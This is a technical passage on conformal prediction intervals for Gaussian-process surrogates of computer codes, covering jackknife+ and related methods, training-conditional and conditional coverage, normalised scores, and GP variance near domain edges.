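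Full conformal prediction needs a modified score when the surrogate interpolates. The surrogate passes through every point once it is refitted with (x, y) included, so all the errors are zero and no candidate is ever excluded. Pion and Vazquez (2024) describe a version by Papadopoulos for GPs that scores each of the n + 1 points by predicting it from the other n.

The obstacle is computation. Testing 200 candidate outputs at each of 1,000 new inputs would take 200,000 fits. Some surrogates allow shortcuts. A GP's prediction is linear in the candidate output if the hyperparameters stay fixed, and Papadopoulos uses this to find the interval efficiently. For polynomial chaos expansions, which are sums of orthogonal polynomials, Hatstatt and colleagues treat the two ends of the interval as the roots of two equations. They can solve these analytically when the expansion has fixed terms, but not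 when it is sparse, because the choice of terms then depends on the data.

The jackknife takes less computation. The analyst computes the leave-one-out cross-validation error of every run and uses the k-th smallest as the margin around the prediction of the surrogate fitted to all n runs. This usually works well, but it has no general guarantee, because the errors come from surrogates fitted to n − 1 runs and the prediction comes from a surrogate fitted to n. Barber and colleagues construct a fitting method that is always less accurate with n runs than with n − 1, and the jackknife's coverage for it is zero. In their simulations, coverage was also extremely poor in a more realistic case, least-squares regression with about as many data points as input variables.

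They propose the jackknife+ as a repair. For each run i, the method takes the prediction at the new input from the surrogate fitted without run i, then subtracts and adds the size of run i's leave-one-out error. This gives n lower ends and n upper ends. With 19 runs at 90%, the interval goes from the second smallest lower end to the second largest upper end. If no single run affects the prediction much, the result is almost the same as the jackknife's. If leaving out one run changes the prediction at the new input a lot, the interval takes those changes into account.

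The jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. The factor of 2 comes from comparing errors across different surrogates. For each pair of cases among the n runs and the new case, the proof compares the two errors of a surrogate fitted to all the other cases. The jackknife+ can miss the new output only if the new case has the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n comparisons, which is 18 out of 19 for 19 runs at 90%.

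At most three of the 20 cases can lose to 18 or more others. If one surrogate supplied all the errors, they would form a single ranking and only the two worst cases, or 10%, could lose that often. Here every pair has its own surrogate, so the comparisons can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Three cases can each lose to the 17 others and to one another in turn, which makes 18 losses each. Four cases can't, because the six comparisons among them need six winners and 18 losses leave each case only one win. By exchangeability, the new case is among the three with probability at most 3/20, so the coverage is at least 85%. As n grows, the same counting gives a coverage bound that approaches 1 − 2α.

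In practice the jackknife+ usually covers close to 1 − α, and Barber and colleagues prove that it does when the fitting method is stable, meaning that removing one run rarely changes the prediction by much. The jackknife-minmax guarantees 1 − α coverage without that condition. It takes the lowest and highest of the n leave-one-out predictions and extends the interval beyond each by the jackknife's margin, but they find the resulting intervals generally too wide. Their CV+ method needs fewer fits because it removes groups of runs instead of single ones.

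| Method | Guaranteed marginal coverage | Fits of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 − α | 1 |
| Full conformal | 1 − α | 1 for every candidate output at every new input, unless a shortcut exists |
| Jackknife | none | n + 1 |
| Jackknife+ | 1 − 2α | n, plus 1 if the user wants a single central prediction |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1 − α | n |
| CV+ with K groups | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) | K |

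For most designs the n fits are practical, because fitting a GP to 50 points takes a fraction of the time of one run of the code. A GP also has exact formulas for its leave-one-out predictions if the hyperparameters stay fixed. Estimating these from all n runs is convenient, but each left-out run then influences its own prediction, and the proof no longer strictly applies.

### Coverage for the surrogate in hand

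The guarantees in the table are marginal, so the coverage from any one calibration set can be above or below the average.

For split conformal prediction, the distribution of the coverage around that average is known exactly. Each calibration error has a percentile among all the errors this surrogate could make on random inputs. If the calibration inputs are independent draws and the errors have a continuous distribution, these percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is the percentile of the margin q, so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers. It therefore has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the code and the surrogate. Its mean is p = k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 2)).

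With 19 calibration scores and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and one in twelve gives less than 80%. The standard deviation falls to about 3 points with 99 scores and just under 1 with 999. For 100 scores, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report that about 46% of predictors have coverage below 90% and about 10% have coverage below 86%.

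They propose replacing the marginal guarantee for surrogates with few runs. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method uses the smallest k for which the Beta distribution puts at least that level of probability above the minimum. For a minimum of 90% with 95% confidence and 100 scores, this means using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises the average coverage to about 95% and widens the intervals.

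With the 19 errors in the example, no finite margin meets this demand. Even using the largest error as the margin would leave a 13.5% chance of coverage below 90%, and meeting the demand takes at least 29 calibration runs. If the engineer accepts a minimum coverage of 80%, the largest error is enough, with a confidence of about 98.6%, and the margin grows from 2.6 to 4.0. The same calculation can find the minimum coverage of an existing interval at a chosen confidence. For the original margin of 2.6, that minimum is about 81% at 90% confidence.

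The idea is older than its use for surrogates. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved guarantees of this type for split conformal prediction and linked them to the classical theory of tolerance regions, which *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* traces back to Wilks in 1941. Vovk also gives a simple formula showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of misses is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 19 scores and δ = 0.1, this guarantees coverage of only 65%, against 81% from the exact distribution, so the exact calculation is worth doing for small calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues mainly add a procedure and software that an engineer can apply directly, and the observation that the procedure matters most when an analyst calibrates separate regions with few runs in each.

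The Beta distribution applies only to split conformal prediction. *Training-conditional coverage* proves that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have no comparable guarantee. For any continuous distribution of inputs, there is a fitting method that gives almost no coverage for a share of roughly α of the training sets and almost complete coverage for the rest, so the average is still 1 − α. The proof's lower bound on that share is α − 6√(log n / n), which for α = 0.1 stays negative until n reaches about 38,000. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can prove a general guarantee without some condition on the fitting method, but it doesn't show that a design of 50 runs can fail in this way. *PRESCCO* (2026), which builds prediction intervals for patients whose records are partly censored, reports that Liang and Barber derived a guarantee in 2025 from one such condition, stability.

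CV+ has a guarantee for a single training set, but it is useful only when the groups are large. With 100 runs in five groups, it guarantees only that the miss rate is at most about 82%, at 90% confidence. A user with few runs can choose a split conformal interval, whose coverage has a known spread but whose surrogate is fitted to a third less data, or a jackknife+ interval from a better surrogate, whose coverage probably varies less but has no proven limit on that variation. The jackknife+ seems preferable when removing any single run barely changes the surrogate, which the analyst can check from the leave-one-out fits.

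### Coverage in one part of the input space

More calibration runs bring the coverage of a given surrogate closer to 90%, but they don't spread it evenly. Suppose a code is smooth over 80% of the inputs and rough over the other 20%. Intervals with 97.5% coverage in the smooth region and 60% in the rough one satisfy the guarantee exactly:

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

Coverage differs between the regions because they have different errors but share a single margin, as with a GP that has one scale for the whole space. Here the errors are normal and about 2.7 times as large in the rough region as in the smooth one. The shared margin is 2.24 standard deviations of the smooth region's errors. In the same units, covering 90% in each region would take a margin of 1.64 in the smooth region and about 4.4 in the rough one. A user who mostly asks about the rough region therefore gets intervals about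 half as wide as needed. A calibration set of a million runs would give the same margin unless the analyst chose a score that corrects for the difference in error size.

### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Vovk proved the exact form of this impossibility, a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at every input for every possible distribution. If the inputs are continuous, then at almost every input its prediction set is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.

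A sketch for deterministic codes shows why. Let f be any code and E a region so small that the n runs almost never land in it. Let g equal f outside E and return one million inside. By assumption, the method covers the output of g at inputs in E with probability 90%. But when no run lands in E, f and g give identical data and therefore identical intervals. So the interval for f at inputs in E must also contain one million with a probability of almost 90%. The same holds for every other number. An interval that contains each number with a probability near 90% has infinite length on average.

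The argument depends on the spike that no run has hit. A GP can give finite intervals with coverage at every input because it assigns almost no probability to codes like g, which have such a spike. This is an assumption about how the code behaves between runs, and the theorem implies that calibration cannot replace it.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that can occur repeatedly, such as a categorical setting. For these, an analyst can calibrate with earlier cases at exactly the same input. This is no use with a deterministic code, because a single run at that input already gives the answer.

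Weakening the demand slightly doesn't help much. In their paper on conditional inference, Barber and colleagues ask for 1 − α coverage in every region that holds at least a share δ of the inputs, rather than at every input. An easy way to get this is to run an ordinary conformal method at the level 1 − αδ, because even if all the misses fell inside one such region, they would make up at most a share α of it. For 90% coverage in any region with 20% of the inputs, the level is 98%, which requires at least 49 calibration runs. In the example with the smooth and rough regions, the single margin would be about 4.4, which is right for the rough region but 2.7 times what the smooth one needs.

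Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this in average length when "every region" includes sets of any shape. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals around a conditional mean or median, so the obstacle isn't limited to prediction.

### Coverage by group and other partial answers

The demand can be met if the analyst names the regions in advance. The simplest method is to sort the calibration runs into non-overlapping groups and calibrate each group separately, so that the rank argument applies within each one. Vovk tested this on e-mail classification with a target error rate of 5%. When all messages were calibrated together, the error rate, averaged over eight random splits, was 3.6% for legitimate mail and 9.1% for spam. When the two were calibrated separately, it was just over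 5% for both.

The groups may depend on the training runs but not on the calibration errors. An analyst could therefore group the inputs by the GP's posterior standard deviation, but not by where the calibration errors were large.

Calibrating separately within a region takes more runs. Of the 19 calibration runs in the earlier example, about 4 would fall into a region with 20% of the inputs, and a finite 90% interval needs 9. It would take about 45 calibration runs to expect 9 there, and even then the coverage in that region would vary a lot from one calibration set to another. Vovk advises keeping typical groups above about 100 runs, which would mean about 500 calibration runs in total.

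For regions that overlap, Barber and colleagues give each input the largest margin required by any region that contains it. The regions come from a family of simple shapes, such as all balls that contain at least a share δ of the inputs. For the intervals to be reasonably narrow, the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many points its shapes can separate in every possible way, should be much smaller than δn/log²n. Balls in a space of six inputs have a VC dimension of 7, but with δ = 0.2 and n = 1,000 calibration runs, δn/log²n is only about 4. The condition leaves out constants, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the approach needs more calibration runs than a slow code can provide.

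Gibbs and colleagues go further by rewriting the goal. Coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input is equivalent to

E[ f(X) · (1{Y is in the interval at X} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f of the input, where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the misses have to balance out under every possible weighting of the inputs. Asking for this with constant f alone gives back marginal coverage. Asking for it with functions that equal 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside gives coverage by group, and here the groups may overlap. The user chooses a class of functions between these extremes and the theorem's impossible one.

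Their method replaces the single margin q with a margin that varies over the inputs. It fits this margin by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the scores as a function of the input, and it includes the unknown score of the new case in the fit, much as full conformal prediction does. For a finite list of groups, the coverage in each group G is at least 1 − α. If the scores are continuous it is also at most

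1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × probability of G)

Suppose the groups are the whole input space and a rough region with 20% of the inputs. With 999 calibration runs, coverage in the rough region lies between 90% and 91%. With 99 runs, the upper limit on coverage is 100%, so the intervals in the rough region might be far too wide and still satisfy the bound. A randomised variant gives exactly 90% coverage in every group.

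In one of their simulations, with a single input between 0 and 5, ordinary split conformal prediction gave a band of constant width that reached the target coverage overall but not in the two test regions. The new method adapted its width and reached the target in both regions as well as overall. They also compared the new method with plain quantile regression, which leaves the new case out of the fit. With 5 to 10 functions in the class for every 100 calibration points, plain quantile regression had coverage noticeably below the target, while the new method stayed close to it.

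These guarantees also average over calibration sets. The plain version has a guarantee for a single calibration set, but that guarantee tightens much more slowly with more data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes research on coverage for a given calibration set as increasingly popular.

Once the class of functions has as many free coefficients as there are scores, the regression passes through every score exactly, and the interval becomes the whole number line. For rich classes, Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty on complicated margins. The penalty rules out exact coverage, but their method estimates how far the coverage departs from 1 − α under a given weighting of the inputs, and these estimates matched the observed coverage in their simulations. The user can then see in which regions the intervals cover less than their nominal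 level.

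## Making conformal intervals vary with location

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every prediction the same margin q, so its intervals have the same width everywhere. Several other versions give widths that vary, though not always usefully. For GP surrogates, the usual way to control the variation is to divide each error by the GP's posterior standard deviation before ranking the errors.

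### Widths that vary without anyone asking

Take full conformal prediction with a GP that has a noise term. (Its prediction is the same as that of kernel ridge regression, the name that much of this literature uses.) The simplest score is the in-sample error, meaning the error that the refitted surrogate makes at a case it was fitted to. Burnaev and Nazarov (2016), in *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression*, relate it to the leave-one-out error at the same case:

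in-sample error = leave-one-out error × (noise variance / predictive variance)

The predictive variance is the GP's variance for a noisy output at that input, given all the other cases. It is large at influential inputs, where the other cases give little information about the output and the refitted curve bends towards the case's own output. Ranking the in-sample errors is therefore the same as ranking the leave-one-out errors after dividing each by its predictive variance, so influential inputs get wider intervals.

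Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, work out how much wider. Each run i contributes one possible endpoint at a new input x, which is the prediction m(x) plus the run's own in-sample error multiplied by

predictive variance at x / noise variance

apart from a factor that is close to 1 when there are many runs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the GP's predictive standard deviation is 0.2 at one input and 0.6 at another. The multipliers are 4 and 36, so the interval is nine times as wide at the less certain input. If the GP is right, it should be only three times as wide.

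The jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax intervals vary for another reason. Their endpoints come from the n leave-one-out surrogates, which disagree more in some places than in others. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, writes that the jackknife+ has no way of accounting for how difficult an input is. It has no deliberate way, but its width still varies with this disagreement. The effect is clearest in the minmax version, whose width is twice the margin plus the gap between the highest and lowest leave-one-out predictions. With a margin of 0.7, the width is 1.5 where the gap is 0.1 and 2.4 where it is 1.0. But the disagreement measures how much the surrogate depends on single runs, not how wrong it is. If no run has hit a narrow dip, all the leave-one-out surrogates will agree there and miss it.

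### Dividing by the posterior standard deviation

A normalised score makes the adjustment explicit:

s(x, y) = |y − m(x)| / max(δ, σ(x)^β)

Here σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation, β is an exponent that sets how strongly the width responds to it, and δ is a small positive floor that prevents division by zero. In the split version, q is the k-th smallest score among the calibration runs, exactly as with absolute errors. An output y belongs in the interval at x if s(x, y) ≤ q. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives the interval

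m(x) ± q · max(δ, σ(x)^β)

The rank argument still holds because m and σ come from the training runs alone. The GP determines how the interval width varies across the inputs, and the conformal quantile scales all the widths by the same factor.

The GP's fitted variance τ² therefore no longer affects the intervals, provided the floor is too small to matter. If τ were half as large, every σ(x) would halve, the quantile would double (for β = 1) and the intervals would stay the same. The length-scales still matter because they change the ratio of σ at one input to σ at another.

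Suppose the posterior standard deviation is 0.2 at three quarters of the inputs and 0.6 at the rest. At the 90% level, the calibration runs give a quantile of 0.7 for the raw errors and 2.1 for the errors normalised with β = 1. The table compares the resulting intervals. Its coverage figures assume normal errors with standard deviations 28% larger than the GP's at every input, which is roughly what the two quantiles imply.

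| Interval | Margin where σ = 0.2 | Margin where σ = 0.6 | Average margin | Coverage where σ = 0.2 | Coverage where σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP's own 90% interval | ±0.33 | ±0.99 | 0.49 | 80% | 80% |
| Conformal, raw errors (β = 0) | ±0.70 | ±0.70 | 0.70 | 99% | 64% |
| Conformal, normalised (β = 1) | ±0.42 | ±1.26 | 0.63 | 90% | 90% |
| Conformal, normalised (β = 2) | ±0.38 | ±3.45 | 1.15 | 87% | nearly 100% |

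The GP's intervals vary in width with location as they should, but they are too narrow. The constant interval reaches 90% coverage on average by covering too much at the easy inputs and too little at the hard ones. With β = 1, the normalised interval corrects the scale of the GP's intervals, keeps their variation with location, and is narrower on average than the constant interval.

With many calibration runs, a calibrated GP would give a quantile near 1.645, the normal multiplier for 90%. The quantile here is 2.1, and the ratio 2.1/1.645 is 1.28, so the GP's 90% intervals should have been 28% wider. A ratio below 1 would have meant that they were too wide.

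This ratio is noisy when there are few runs. For a GP that is exactly right, 19 calibration scores give a ratio between about 0.74 and 1.43 in nine cases out of ten, so 1.28 would be no evidence of overconfidence. With 99 scores the range shrinks to about 0.87 to 1.16, and 1.28 would be a clear sign of it. The ratio also depends on the nominal level. With the Laplace errors described earlier, it is 0.73 at the 50% level, 0.99 at 90% and 1.26 at 99%.

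### Choosing the exponent and the floor

Pion and Vazquez (2024) call β = 1 a sensible choice because, if the GP is right, the error divided by σ(x) has a standard normal distribution at every input. All the scores then come from one distribution, so a single quantile gives the same coverage everywhere. This also works when the GP is wrong, as long as the ratio has the same distribution, normal or not, at every input.

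Other exponents distort the shape. With β = 2 the score divides by the variance, as full conformal prediction does implicitly when it uses in-sample errors. The table shows what this does even when σ(x) has the right shape: intervals at uncertain inputs become enormous and those at easy inputs slightly too narrow. On data drawn from the assumed GP, Papadopoulos found that dividing by the variance nearly doubled the average width of the 90% intervals compared with dividing by the standard deviation. (His own parameter γ is a root of the variance, so β = 2/γ.)

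An exponent between 0 and 1 is a compromise for an analyst who only partly trusts the GP. With β = 0.5, the widths at the two kinds of input would differ by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3. On one of the real data sets Papadopoulos tried, exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 gave slightly narrower intervals than an exponent of 1. But if an analyst tries several exponents on the calibration runs and keeps the one that gives the narrowest intervals, the score depends on the calibration data and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

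The floor δ matters more for surrogates than for noisy regression, because an interpolating GP has σ(x) = 0 at every design point, so the margin there shrinks only to qδ. This is harmless if δ is far below the typical value of σ(x)^β. Otherwise, the floor makes the interval widths more uniform, and with δ = 0.3 in the example their ratio would be 2 instead of 3. When β = 1, δ also has the units of the output, so a value that is negligible for a voltage in millivolts may be much larger than σ(x) if the data are converted to volts.

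### Constructions that use every run

Published methods for GPs mostly avoid holding out runs and rely on leave-one-out errors. A GP with fixed hyperparameters gives these without any refitting. If C is the covariance matrix of all the outputs, with any noise or nugget included, then run i has

leave-one-out error = [C⁻¹y]ᵢ / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

leave-one-out variance = 1 / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

and the normalised score follows from these two numbers.

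Papadopoulos builds full conformal GP regression on these formulas. The error formula is linear in the outputs and the variance formula doesn't contain them, so the normalised leave-one-out score of each of the n + 1 cases is the absolute value of a linear function of the candidate output y. The rank of the new case can therefore change only where its score equals the score of some run, which happens at no more than two values of y per run. The algorithm finds and sorts these values, then checks the rank once in each gap between neighbours. This gives the exact set of accepted outputs without a grid of candidates.

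In general the accepted set could have holes, though Papadopoulos never saw one in his experiments and suggests filling any that occur. With β = 1 there can't be any, because the score of the new case rises more steeply with y than the score of any run. The outputs that each run supports therefore form a single interval around m(x).

Jaber and colleagues adapt the jackknife+ instead, and call the result J+GP. For each run i, they take the GP fitted without that run, with mean m₋ᵢ and standard deviation σ₋ᵢ. The construction has three steps:

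1. Score the omitted run: Rᵢ = |yᵢ − m₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| / max(δ, σ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)^β).
2. At the new input x, compute a lower and an upper end, m₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ · max(δ, σ₋ᵢ(x)^β).
3. Sort the n lower ends and the n upper ends separately and pick from each list as the ordinary jackknife+ does.

For a run with a score of 2, the ends are thus 0.4 from its prediction where the standard deviation is 0.2, and 1.2 away where it is 0.6. Their J-minmax-GP uses the same scores in the jackknife-minmax. They say they do not know whether GPs meet the stability condition under which the jackknife+ has close to 1 − α coverage.

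All of these scores ignore the direction of the error, which is a drawback when a surrogate errs mostly one way. A code whose output is flat apart from a few tall peaks is an example, since a surrogate that misses the peaks will have small errors above the truth and occasional large ones below it. Pion and Vazquez (2024) keep the sign in their variant, asymJ+GP:

Rᵢ = (yᵢ − m₋ᵢ(xᵢ)) / max(δ, σ₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

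Each run now contributes one value at x, m₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ · max(δ, σ₋ᵢ(x)), and the interval leaves out a share α/2 of the sorted values at each end. Suppose 19 signed scores range from −1.2 to 3.5, and the second largest in absolute size is 2.6. If the leave-one-out surrogates agree at x, the absolute score gives an interval from 2.6 standard deviations below the prediction to 2.6 above. The signed score gives an interval from 1.2 below to 3.5 above, which is slightly narrower and extends further on the side where the surrogate's errors are larger.

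The signed version needs more runs because each end of the interval has its own miss rate of α/2. A finite 90% interval takes at least 19 runs, compared with 9 for the absolute version, and with only 19 runs each end is set by the most extreme error on its side. In their experiments, asymJ+GP gave somewhat wider intervals on average than J+GP. They recommend asymJ+GP mainly for functions with such excursions.

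Signed scores can also give a whole distribution instead of one interval. Vovk and colleagues did this for kernel ridge regression, and Pion and Vazquez (2025) extend it to interpolating GPs under the name CPS-GP. They start from full conformal prediction with signed normalised scores and β = 1. Each run i has a threshold cᵢ, and the new case's score exceeds the score of run i exactly when the candidate output exceeds cᵢ. The predicted probability that the output is at most y is roughly the number of thresholds below y divided by n + 1.

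The absolute score can't be used for this. As y increases, the absolute error falls until y reaches the prediction and then grows again, so its rank doesn't increase steadily from 0 to 1 as a distribution function must.

The resulting distribution is a step function with n steps, and it gives an interval at any level. With 19 runs, the 90% interval extends from the smallest threshold to the largest. Each prediction takes about n² operations plus sorting, roughly as much work as computing the GP's variance. Pion and Vazquez point out that the steps are awkward for optimisation algorithms that need a smooth density, which is one reason they also developed the generalised normal method described earlier.

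| Method | Error keeps its sign | Result | Guaranteed marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal GP | no | interval | 1 − α |
| J+GP | no | interval | 1 − 2α |
| J-minmax-GP | no | interval | 1 − α |
| asymJ+GP | yes | interval | 1 − 2α |
| CPS-GP | yes | distribution | 1 − α, exact if steps are split at random |

As with the ordinary jackknife+, the guarantees no longer strictly apply when the hyperparameters come from the same n runs. Pion and Vazquez (2025) explain that this happens in the full conformal methods because the maximum likelihood values depend on the n runs but not on the new case, so the method no longer treats the n + 1 cases alike. Choosing the hyperparameters on separate runs restores the guarantee. Refitting them for every candidate also restores it, but the straight-line formulas then no longer hold.

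For most designs, these methods probably give similar intervals. When no single run has much influence, the surrogates fitted with runs left out are nearly the same as the full one, and every method in the table returns m(x) plus σ(x) times a quantile of past standardised errors.

### What conformal calibration costs when the model is right

A user who trusts the GP might worry that conformal prediction gives up precision for an unneeded guarantee. Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, calculated the loss of precision in a simple case, where the output is a linear function of a fixed number of input variables plus normal noise of standard deviation s, and the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. They compared the Bayesian interval, computed with the correct s, to a full conformal interval that uses signed in-sample errors.

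In their theorem, the gap between the two upper endpoints, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

p(1 − p) / f(z)² − s²c

where p = 1 − α/2, z is the p-quantile of the noise, f is the density of the noise and c is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the distribution of the inputs. The same holds for the lower endpoints. The endpoints therefore differ by an amount of order n^(−1/2).

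When s = 1, the standard deviation of the gap at the 90% level is about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 observations, compared with a Bayesian margin of about 1.65. At the 99% level it is nearly 4.9/√n, or 0.49 for 100 observations, compared with a margin of 2.58. The standard deviation grows with the level because the conformal endpoint depends on the few observations in the tail, whereas the Bayesian endpoint uses the normal formula for the tail.

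In the proof, each run contributes a possible endpoint, equal to the prediction plus the run's error multiplied by an adjustment for influence, as in the kernel formula above. With a fixed number of input variables, every observation's influence fades quickly as n grows, so the conformal endpoint approaches the prediction plus an empirical quantile of n errors. The rate comes from that quantile, which has an error of order n^(−1/2).

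This result covers linear regression with noise, so it doesn't quite show that conformal calibration loses little efficiency for GPs, though it is often cited for that. Burnaev and Vovk leave the kernel case to future research. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel has, in effect, infinitely many input variables, so the influence of a single run need not fade in the same way. The result also assumes noise, which a deterministic code doesn't have. Burnaev and Nazarov's simulations with a Gaussian kernel suggest that little is lost there either. The theorem is also about large n, and Burnaev and Vovk note that the conformal interval can be much worse for small samples.

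When the model is wrong, however, conformal ridge regression stays valid but loses efficiency, so its predictions are at worst useless but harmless, while Bayesian predictions can mislead, according to *Hedging predictions in machine learning*. But conformal coverage holds only on average, so the intervals can still mislead at a particular input.

### When σ(x) has the wrong shape

Normalising with β = 1 multiplies σ(x) by the same number at every x, so, like the other rescalings described earlier, it does not change the relative widths of the intervals.

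Vovk and colleagues give an example with noisy data in which the input x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the output is uniform between −x and x. They trained on 1,000 observations and found hardly any difference between the predicted distributions at x = 0, where the output is always 0, and at x = 1, where it can be anything from −1 to 1. A correct 90% interval would be ±0.9x. A single margin for all inputs has to be about ±0.59 to cover 90% of outputs on average, which gives 100% coverage for every x below 0.59 and only 59% at x = 1.

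The GP's standard deviation doesn't help here, because it depends on where the observations are and on a noise level that the model takes to be the same everywhere. After 1,000 observations, it consists almost entirely of that noise level. The same failure occurs with a deterministic code that is rough in one region and smooth in another, if the design covers both equally well. A stationary GP then has about the same σ(x) in both regions, so dividing by it still gives intervals that cover 97.5% in the smooth region and 60% in the rough one, as in the earlier example.

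A misleading σ(x) can make the intervals worse than constant-width ones. The GP in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.2 at three quarters of the inputs and 0.6 at the rest. If the surrogate's errors had a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, a constant margin of 1.645 would cover 90% at every input. The normalised margins would be 1.5 and 4.5, which cover 87% and nearly 100%, and the intervals would be 37% wider on average. The marginal guarantee holds in both cases, so the overall coverage would not reveal the problem.

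One response is to keep the normalised score but replace σ(x) with a measure of difficulty that depends on the outputs. Papadopoulos lists several that others have used with different surrogates, including the average error of the nearest observations, the predictions of a second model trained on the first model's errors, and the disagreement among the members of an ensemble. When a method reuses the same runs for training and calibration, the difficulty at run i has to be computed without that run's error, or the score would partly divide the error by itself. Vovk and colleagues suggest a different score, the probability that a more flexible Bayesian model, with noise that varies over the inputs, assigns to values below y. They add that such noise is known to be hard to model well, including with GPs.

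### Scores built from quantiles

Quantile-based scores drop the standard deviation altogether. Jaber and colleagues trace the idea of adaptivity to work by Romano, Patterson and Candès in 2019, who proposed a score of this type for split conformal prediction. For a 90% interval, the analyst trains one model to estimate the 5th percentile of the output at each input, lo(x), and another to estimate the 95th, hi(x). Such a model minimises a lopsided penalty. For the 95th percentile, it costs 19 times as much to predict one unit too low as one unit too high, which pushes the curve up until about 5% of the outputs lie above it. The score of a calibration run is

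s(x, y) = max( lo(x) − y, y − hi(x) )

The score is the distance by which the output lies outside the band, and it is negative if the output is inside. If q is the usual k-th smallest score, the interval runs from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q.

Suppose the band goes from 2 to 3 at a calm input and from 1 to 6 at a rough one, and that q = 0.3. The intervals are then 1.7 to 3.3 and 0.7 to 6.3. They need not be symmetric around any prediction, and their shape comes from the outputs, so a region of large scatter gets a wide band even if it has many observations. The correction adds the same amount at both inputs, whereas normalising multiplies, so it widens the band by 60% at the calm input and by 12% at the rough one. Like normalising, it leaves a band with the wrong shape mostly unchanged.

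A deterministic code has a single output at each input, so the 5th and 95th percentiles there are equal, and a flexible model fitted to exact outputs would shrink the band to zero width. The percentiles have to describe the surrogate's errors over a neighbourhood instead. Estimating a 90th percentile of those errors takes dozens of runs per neighbourhood, more than a design of 50 runs in six dimensions can provide. The two-GP method by Acharki and colleagues is an alternative, but Jaber and colleagues object that it still relies heavily on the code behaving like a Gaussian process.

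With few runs, a modest compromise seems more promising. An analyst could use the method of Gibbs and colleagues with just two functions, a constant and the GP's standard deviation. The margin would then be

a + b·σ(x)

with a and b estimated from the absolute errors. The constant interval is the case b = 0, and the normalised one with β = 1 is the case a = 0. If the GP's standard deviation carries no information about the errors, b will tend to come out near zero, which guards against the 37% penalty in the example above. It wouldn't help with a rough region that σ(x) fails to single out, which the analyst would still have to name in advance.

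## Interval width near edges and in sparse regions

The GP's posterior standard deviation may not increase where the function is rough, but it does increase with distance from the runs. This matters most near the edges of the input range and in gaps in the design, where a constant-width conformal interval is no wider than elsewhere.

### Neighbours on one side only

A Gaussian process's posterior variance is higher on average near the edges of the domain. An input in the middle of the design has runs on both sides, and the surrogate interpolates between them, but beyond the last run it has to extrapolate. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) explains the effect through the neighbourhood of each input, the region within which the kernel's correlations are strong. At an edge, part of that neighbourhood lies outside the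 domain, where there are no runs, so fewer runs are informative about the input.

The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, variance 1 and length-scale 1 is exp(−|x − x′|), which is simple enough to show how much higher the predictive variance is near an edge. The correlation over two adjacent distances a and b is the product of the correlations over each, because e^(−(a + b)) = e^(−a) · e^(−b). Suppose the code has a single input and the runs lie on a regular grid with spacing h.

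Take an input x at distance t beyond the last run. Its correlation with the last run is e^(−t). Its correlation with any earlier run is e^(−t) times the last run's own correlation with that earlier run. The column k(x) is therefore e^(−t) times the last column of K, so K⁻¹k(x) gives the last run a weight of e^(−t) and every other run a weight of zero. The posterior variance is

σ²(x) = 1 − e^(−2t)

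Now take an input midway between two runs. Only these two neighbours matter, for the same reason. Let c = e^(−h/2) be its correlation with each of them, so that their correlation with each other is c². By symmetry they get equal weights w, which must satisfy w + c²w = c, so w = c / (1 + c²). The posterior variance is

σ²(x) = 1 − 2wc = (1 − c²) / (1 + c²) = tanh(h/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when that is small. For h = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.316 at a midpoint. Beyond the last run it is 0.426 at t = 0.1 and 0.574 at t = 0.2, and far away it reaches 1, the standard deviation before any runs. The input at t = 0.1 is exactly as far from its nearest run as a midpoint is, and its standard deviation is still 35% larger.

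The contrast is sharper when the runs are random draws. If the runs are closely spaced relative to the length-scale, the variance is about 2ab/(a + b) at an interior input with neighbours at distances a and b, and about 2a at the end of the range, where the only neighbour is at distance a. Averaged over random designs, the variance at the end is three times that in the interior.

The actual errors can follow the same pattern. *A Statistical Learning View of Simple Kriging* (2022) maps the mean squared error of kriging, the geostatisticians' name for GP prediction. With a squared-exponential kernel, the errors were larger near the boundary of the domain. With one input, an engineer can avoid most of the problem by putting a run at each end of the range, but with ten inputs, covering every corner of the domain would take 1,024 runs.

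### What a constant interval does at the edge

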